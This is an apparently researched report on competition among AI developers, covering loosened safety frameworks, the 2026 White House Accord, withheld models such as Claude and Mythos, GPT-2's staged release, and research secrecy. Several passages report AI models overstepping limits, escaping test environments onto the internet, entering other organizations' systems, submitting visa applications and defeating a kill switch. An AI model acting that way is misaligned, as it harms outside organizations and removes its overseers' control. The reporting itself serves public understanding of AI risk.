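OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high-risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger. It also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical-risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

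OpenAI attached conditions to the clause allowing it to loosen its safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability protects few people once it is freely available elsewhere.

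Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the race to the bottom was already speeding up. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, although he was glad that OpenAI had updated it at all.

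Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The company's changelog uses those words to describe a commitment maintained in the October 2024 version of its policy. Version 3.0, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

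Anthropic said it eased its safety restrictions because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive's blunter explanation to TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

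In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic retained some of its promises to delay. These apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to. | It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
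| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments. | It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. |
| Competitors are close, and at least one cannot show that its models are safe. | It makes no promise to delay. |

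The last row is not in the appendix but follows from the other three. It is also where the race models predict the most danger. Because three companies share the frontier, Anthropic can seldom be sure of a large lead, and a single careless competitor would release it from the promise to match the others. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4, from July 2026, still includes the appendix.

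A good argument for conditional promises is that a company that offers to match its rivals' precautions gives them a reason to be careful, while a company that will be careful whatever they do does not. Fudenberg and Koh's results support this if companies can see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic's second promise is conditional in this way, although Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. OpenAI's clause only allows the company to loosen safeguards, so it gives rivals no comparable incentive.

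A critic of Anthropic's change can argue that a promise to stop is useful precisely when competitors keep going. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, with one developer paused and the others racing ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the commitment before the commitment had required it to pause. A defender can answer that a promise the company expected to break would have misled the public, and that revising it openly was more honest.

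Anthropic added disclosure obligations to its policy. It now plans to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports must cover unreleased models that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In some cases outside reviewers will see versions with very few redactions and may publish their disagreements. This gives rivals and the public more information than the earlier policy did, even though the company has more freedom to continue development.

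Marcus's forecast of a race to the bottom has partly come true. Within a year of OpenAI's change, a second leading developer had weakened a written commitment, citing its competitors as a reason. But weakening a written commitment does not necessarily weaken the safeguards in use. Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons, whatever other companies did.

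### The White House Accord

The US government has also tried to get the companies to act together. Leading developers made voluntary commitments on testing to the Biden White House in 2023, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). In May 2026, people at top companies were cooperating with the Trump administration partly to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An executive order in June asked developers to give the government early access to their models. The final order allowed 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported.

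On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk, whose xAI was by then part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

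Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four commitments:

1. Internal controls will monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
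3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted no limit on how fast they train or release models.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) noted that the accord mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Audits could help competitors trust each other only if the competitors learned the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though Desai runs a firm that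 sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", as Basu reported.

The accord set no deadlines at first. In October the task force that Trump had set up to oversee AI told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman said the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines.

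By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on board oversight is softer, as companies "will aim" to have the independent committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

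None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it is too early to judge the forecast that the companies would police themselves under the accord. Hiring an auditor on time will be weak evidence for the forecast, because some signatories already had similar plans. Anthropic's February policy, for example, provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its own procedures. An auditor's finding that led a company to delay a model would be stronger evidence.

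### Cooperation without a slowdown

Shared testing is the strongest evidence that competitors can cooperate. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, including unflattering ones. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could look for problems the safeguards might hide. Both had agreed in 2024 to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test new models before release.

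Companies have disclosed embarrassing failures too. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. A developer that cared only about beating its rivals would have little reason to volunteer such reports, although investigations and the threat of regulation also give developers reasons to disclose.

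This cooperation is real, and people who expected competition to prevent it were wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested models that the other had already released, whereas a mutual slowdown is hard to sustain because companies can secretly make progress on unreleased ones. Developers share test results, warnings and good practice without giving up their competitive position.

The companies show less sign of having coordinated on speed. On the day they signed the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent, and the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

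TechSpot reported that OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". These examples are evidence that a company can pause despite competition. But OpenAI was responding to its own problems, and its rivals had not committed to waiting for it.

The Charter's warning of a late race without time for safety has partly come true. The race has happened, and even Anthropic, which expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, wrote in February 2026 that it could not on its own guarantee the safety of AI able to automate research. But the companies have found time for some precautions, and it is still unknown whether those are adequate for the final stage.

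## Whether holding back a product delays a race

A developer can try to slow a race without anyone else's agreement by keeping a model it has built off the market. Google and Anthropic both had working chatbots in 2022 that the public could not freely use. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, and within weeks its rivals were rushing to catch up.

### The arguments for and against waiting

Competitors learn from a launch that a product works and that people want it, which they would otherwise have to gamble to find out. The launch also brings the company users and money, and investors look for other companies that could do the same. The money pays for compute, and so for more capable models. Executives at rival companies see a threat to their existing business and hurry their own products through review. Keeping a model private should therefore postpone all of this. Helen Toner, then a member of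 OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper in 2023 that praised Anthropic for holding its chatbot back until another company had released something comparable.

The opposing argument is that another company will soon launch something similar anyway, so the same race starts a little later and the cautious developer has less influence over it. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in March 2023, when it wrote that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. OpenAI had another reason to launch ChatGPT. It described the release as a step in "iterative deployment", in which a company uses what it learns from one public model to make the next one safer.

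How long a developer can delay a race by holding back a product depends on how soon its competitors could launch. Suppose company A could launch in November, B in March and C in May, and any of these launches would start a race. If only A waits, the race starts four months later, and if B waits too, it starts six months later. The delay is shorter if B hears about A's model and speeds up.

### Two chatbots that stayed private

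Google's chatbot ran on LaMDA, a language model for conversation. In 2022 the public could try it only through limited demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google (2022) described filters for offensive or dangerous content and techniques for keeping conversations on topic, and said these measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

After ChatGPT came out, Google's staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried about answers that sounded convincing but were wrong. In April 2026, Pichai similarly said that Google had held LaMDA back because it still gave unreliable and possibly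 dangerous answers and needed more training on human feedback, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

These reasons reflect Google's usual product standards and have nothing to do with a race. They gave Google no reason to keep waiting once the chatbot improved or a competitor forced Google to release it.

Anthropic's motives were closer to the theory. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, in line with its stated wish not to speed up the field. It began offering Claude to customers in early 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

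### Why OpenAI launched when it did

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. In mid-November 2022, its executives gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot based on an older model. Kevin Roose reported the change in a New York Times column, which *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduced. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and thought user feedback would help them improve GPT-4.

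A June 2026 Reuters report, published in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, identified the rival as Anthropic. According to four people familiar with the matter, rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November, and Sam Altman ordered a competing product as fast as possible. Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), had instead reported in 2023 that OpenAI shelved its chatbot to work on more specialized tools, then revived it because those tools failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made AI popular. Both accounts could be true, since several executives took part in the decision.

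If Reuters is right, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude partly defeated its own purpose. OpenAI apparently knew that Claude existed but had no assurance that Anthropic would keep holding it back. Holding back a product can reassure rivals only if they know about the decision and expect it to last. Anthropic did not publish its account of the decision until the following March.

OpenAI did not expect much from the launch of ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, its president, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times article quoted by New Savanna (2023). Employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The verdict on both forecasts is "not borne out". A developer trying to delay a race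 by withholding products may not know beforehand which one will start a rush.

### The reaction

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude and keeps it for research. |
| August 2022 | OpenAI begins recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. |
| Mid-November 2022 | OpenAI's executives order a chatbot within two weeks. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT. |
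| December 2022 | Google's management declares a "code red". |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard. |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft presents a version of its Bing search engine that uses OpenAI's technology. |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, Google opens Bard to the public and Anthropic starts to offer Claude. |

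Google's response is the best evidence that a launch can make a rival less cautious. Shortly before Christmas, its top lawyer, Kent Walker, told four employees to redo a presentation they had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting about product safety. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reported that the company's whole agenda had changed in nine days. Pichai wanted a set of AI products ready immediately, and Walker had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to drop their usual caution.

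Google planned to unveil 20 AI products in 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). Quartz reported that Google gave its AI team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. The Information reported that by the time Bard was on the market, a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare could be ready in a week, and a legal review could be finished within a day. Meta employees wrote memos asking for faster approval of AI products, according to a Washington Post article that Kowatek copied.

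When Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*, he explained that it ran on LaMDA. Google therefore answered ChatGPT mainly by releasing technology it already had.

### How much later the rush might have come

If ChatGPT's November launch had been cancelled, OpenAI's first popular chatbot would probably have come out about three and a half months later and run on a better model. OpenAI's staff had considered launching an assistant together with GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4 did come out that month.

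It is harder to say what would have happened if OpenAI had released no chatbot at all. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own "maybe a few months down the line". He said this almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when Google was widely thought to have handled the race badly, so he had a motive to make the gap sound short. His estimate looks optimistic, since Google had been reluctant to release LaMDA throughout 2022 and hurried Bard out only because of ChatGPT.

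But companies other than Google were also developing chatbots. Anthropic had Claude, and Google's sister company DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback that could also search the internet, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the chatbot company Inflection several months before ChatGPT appeared, according to ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. With so many similar projects under way, a delay of several years is hard to believe. A delay of a few months to a year is more plausible, though this is a guess based on release plans.

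By the same reasoning, Anthropic deserves some credit for holding Claude back. If it had released Claude in the summer of 2022 and the public had reacted as it did to ChatGPT, the rush would have started several months earlier. That reaction was not guaranteed. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot flopped that year, and Meta withdrew Galactica, another language model, after three days.

### A delay in attention and a delay in capability

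ChatGPT changed public opinion of AI long before it affected AI capabilities. It ran on an improved version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and competitors complained that the underlying technology was not very new. When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, a much better model, and had been testing it for months, so holding back ChatGPT would not have delayed GPT-4.

The launch could affect capability only later, through money and staff. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million by early February. Pichai moved several teams to AI products. Companies need time to build data centres with new money and then train models in them, so most of the effect on capability would have come well after the first wave of chatbots.

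Some of that money would have come without ChatGPT. *Supremacy*, a book about the race to build AI, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was very impressed by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that uses OpenAI's technology. He and his chief technology officer soon urged Microsoft's product groups to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft already had a strong reason to invest more, but ChatGPT's success may have increased the amount or brought the deal forward.

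Launching a few months later would have delayed the attention by the same amount. It would probably have delayed progress in capability by less, because researchers were already training new models and the largest investor was already committed. How much less is unknown, since nobody can observe the models that companies would have trained with less money.

### What the ChatGPT case can show

The case is strong evidence that one launch can change rivals' plans within weeks. Google shortened its reviews and redirected teams in direct response to ChatGPT, as people inside the company said. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* concluded that the release "probably pushed others to deployment".

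The verdict on whether withholding a product slows AI development overall is "cannot be scored", because there was only one ChatGPT launch and there is no comparable industry without one. The estimates of what would have happened otherwise come mostly from executives who want to look either prudent or inventive.

The prediction that a rival would launch soon after a cautious developer held back came true when OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same year that Anthropic chose to keep Claude private. The prediction that a cautious developer would lose its influence was only partly right. Reuters reported that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, and Google spent 2023 defending its reputation. But Goldman reported that in December 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" because Google's Gemini 3 was threatening ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic are both among the three leaders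 in 2026, so being late set them back a lot, but only temporarily.

### The forecast OpenAI commissioned

OpenAI considered the problem again before it released GPT-4. In the system card, a safety document published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes in the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

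The forecasters predicted that OpenAI would reduce acceleration if it waited another six months, or if it publicized GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3. The system card gives no probabilities or effect sizes, so the published finding is consistent with a six-month wait delaying rivals by six months or by only two weeks.

OpenAI did not wait another six months. It said that concern about acceleration was one reason it had already spent six months on safety research and testing. The launch was not especially quiet either, since Brockman demonstrated GPT-4 in a public livestream that day. The forecast depended on a choice that OpenAI did not make, so it cannot be scored.

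OpenAI itself added the qualification that quiet publicity has limited effect when the public can easily use a new ability. For example, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and many employees did not notice the launch. In December Altman asked Brockman to delete a tweet announcing two million users. People found ChatGPT anyway, because it was free and they could see within a minute what it did.

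By March 2023 a delay might also have achieved less than in November 2022, because Google and Microsoft had already committed themselves publicly. A critic can reply that this is how a race continues, with each company treating the previous launch as a reason not to wait.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a product again, this time publicly. It announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos could find and exploit software security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

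Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and its competitor Google, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools, and to gain time to develop safeguards that could block dangerous requests. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

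The head start over rivals was short. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. In one test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10, a difference too small to rank the two models (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well when its user gave it more help.

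GPT-5.5 cannot have been a response to Mythos, because OpenAI could not have trained and released a frontier model in three weeks. The two companies had reached a similar level independently, so Anthropic could not have delayed its rival by keeping quiet. In any case, Anthropic advertised what Mythos could do, so competitors learned that it was possible even though they could not buy the model.

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, while Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was for trusted partners, according to mythos.one. Days later the US government restricted access to both models on national security grounds. By October Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models.

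Restricted access did spread to OpenAI. In June it gave GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized version of GPT-5.5, to a limited group of authorized software developers. The model scored 85.6% on a test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to InternetUA's *Відповідь Mythos* (2026). In November OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-6 Cyber, again to selected customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that the model had turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, or it may have reached the same conclusion from its own tests and its talks with the US government.

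The restriction did more to help defence than to slow a race. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it extended access to about 150 more organizations. But finding flaws had become easier than fixing them, so defenders' use of the extra weeks was limited by how quickly people could check the reports and repair the software.

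Anthropic had written in April that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, and they spread within weeks. In June it predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had already reached that level, but the forecast was about many companies and the period runs until June 2027, so the verdict is "not yet due". Open-weight models matter most for this forecast because nobody can recall them. In October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view of that danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

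## Forecasts that AI research would stop being published

A developer that keeps a model off the market can still help its rivals by publishing how it built the model. Leading companies routinely published this information in the 2010s. Their papers usually described a network's architecture (how its parts connect), size, training data and training method, and other researchers could often rebuild the system from them.

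In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Whether OpenAI went on to publish less should be judged separately from whether safety was the reason.

OpenAI's Charter was forecasting the company's own behaviour, and its founders had already discussed becoming more secretive. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to emails that OpenAI later released. Sutskever was responding to a warning in an article that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use openly shared work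 to build an unsafe AI. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, because it helped with recruitment. The Charter's forecast was therefore partly a plan, and OpenAI deserves little credit for foresight if it just carried the plan out.

### How different kinds of openness affect a race

A year before the Charter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that whether openness is desirable depends on what a laboratory shares.

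| What a laboratory shares | Expected effect on a race |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Competitors end up closer together, so the leader finds it harder to slow down. |
| Data | The effect is similar, though many datasets are useful for only one application. |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | The effect is good, as long as the laboratory doesn't reveal much else. |
| Capabilities and expected progress | The effect is mixed. Governments and the public can prepare, but rivals may race harder. |
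| Goals, plans and governance | The effect is good, because rivals who trust the leader have less reason to cut corners. |

If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them. Making an AI safe might take six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would lose its lead. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. A larger group of close competitors is also more likely to include one that would go ahead without safeguards.

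Bostrom saw benefits in openness too. Outsiders can find safety problems that a laboratory's own staff overlook, since people can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities. Openness also makes a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI, which was one of Musk's reasons for founding OpenAI.

In Gan's 2026 model, companies that publish everything slow down because none can get ahead. This does not necessarily contradict Bostrom, who was worried about a final stage in which the first developer to finish could win a great deal even with a short lead.

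Bostrom also considered a laboratory that starts open and closes later. It should lose little by being open early, because its early findings would have spread by the final stage anyway. But a laboratory that can close at any time cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Sutskever had proposed much the same strategy to Musk, and OpenAI went on to follow it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

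OpenAI first acted on its forecast on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. It published a technical paper but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses. It quoted the Charter's forecast and described the withholding as a possible early sign that the forecast was coming true.

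OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. It then released the model in four sizes over nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the released model | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | OpenAI published the technical paper. |
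| May | 355 million | OpenAI began sharing the two larger models with selected partners. |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI released the full model and its code. |

(OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts use those figures.)

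Between releases, OpenAI and four research institutions studied how people might misuse the model. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2 articles credible, after a person had selected them from the model's outputs, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-weight version. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text.

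By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It is impossible to judge whether the delay prevented any harm. The precaution may have worked, the model may never have been very dangerous, or OpenAI may have missed some misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Objections at the time

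*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that many language researchers thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model but thought its abilities were new and important.

Howard estimated that training a similar model would cost about $100,000. A foreign government could easily pay that for a disinformation campaign, while small organizations that might build defences could not. But withholding the model would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare. He did not know which consideration mattered more.

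Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, was more critical in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, but that people can protect themselves against deceptive ones by learning that the deception is possible. Photoshop, he argued, did little damage because everyone knows that photos can be fake. Zhang also pointed out that OpenAI's sample stories contained obvious errors, including a unicorn with four horns, and suggested that OpenAI at least commit to a release date.

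*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. This is a reasonable objection to the Photoshop comparison, because knowing that text can be fake doesn't tell a reader which text is fake, and a model can produce far more fake text than a person can.

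The critics were right that OpenAI could not keep the technology to itself for long. Researchers at Brown University trained their own version with 1.5 billion weights and published it before OpenAI released the original (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*). But OpenAI did gain roughly half a year. The experiment also had some influence, as other developers, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, held back their largest models too.

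### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, but by the end of 2019 outsiders had both the model and a description of its method. In 2020, OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size (175 billion weights), its architecture and the mix of training data, but it kept the weights private and sold access through an online service. Its stated reasons were that the service would help pay for its research, that few outsiders could run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off customers who misused the model.

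The larger change came with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* said that the model was a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

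OpenAI did publish a great deal about what GPT-4 could do, including its scores on dozens of exams. It also showed that it had predicted some of the model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. But it left out what a competitor would need to build the same model. It said it planned to give further technical details to some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

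The day after the launch, Sutskever told the reporter Vincent (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, 2023) that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more dangerous. Vincent also asked whether OpenAI hid the training data partly for fear of copyright claims. Sutskever answered that training data is technology and that OpenAI hid it for the same reason as the model's size. He did not respond when asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data included pirated material.

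Critics told Vincent that the secrecy could make GPT-4 less safe to use. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said he would not trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow, and that users could not know about similar gaps in GPT-4 without information about its training data. Sutskever conceded that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose.

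Sutskever predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. This forecast was not borne out. In early 2025, after DeepSeek had released its R1 model, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing more of its research. Altman favoured the idea and said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

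### Publication limits at Google

Google had been one of the most open companies, and its researchers invented the transformer and published it in 2017. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, Google told its AI researchers to hold back more of their work, partly because it believed its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao, quoted by Slashdot, blames OpenAI for shifting the industry's norms towards secrecy. Google's timing suggests that the success of ChatGPT mattered more than OpenAI's later silence about GPT-4.

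In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important generative AI research. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing.

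Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* noted that DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competition with OpenAI might have been a reason to publish that research, but DeepMind may have wanted to avoid retaliation or to keep attackers from learning about flaws they could use.

Bostrom had pointed out that a secretive laboratory risks losing staff, because researchers build their reputations by publishing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. The data company that produced the figures suggested that DeepMind's publication rules may have contributed. The rules can't be the main cause, since a quarter of the people who left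 DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, which generally avoids publishing research that would speed up AI capabilities. Staff gave Nolan other reasons, including higher pay, low morale and shares in companies that were about to go public.

### Measuring transparency

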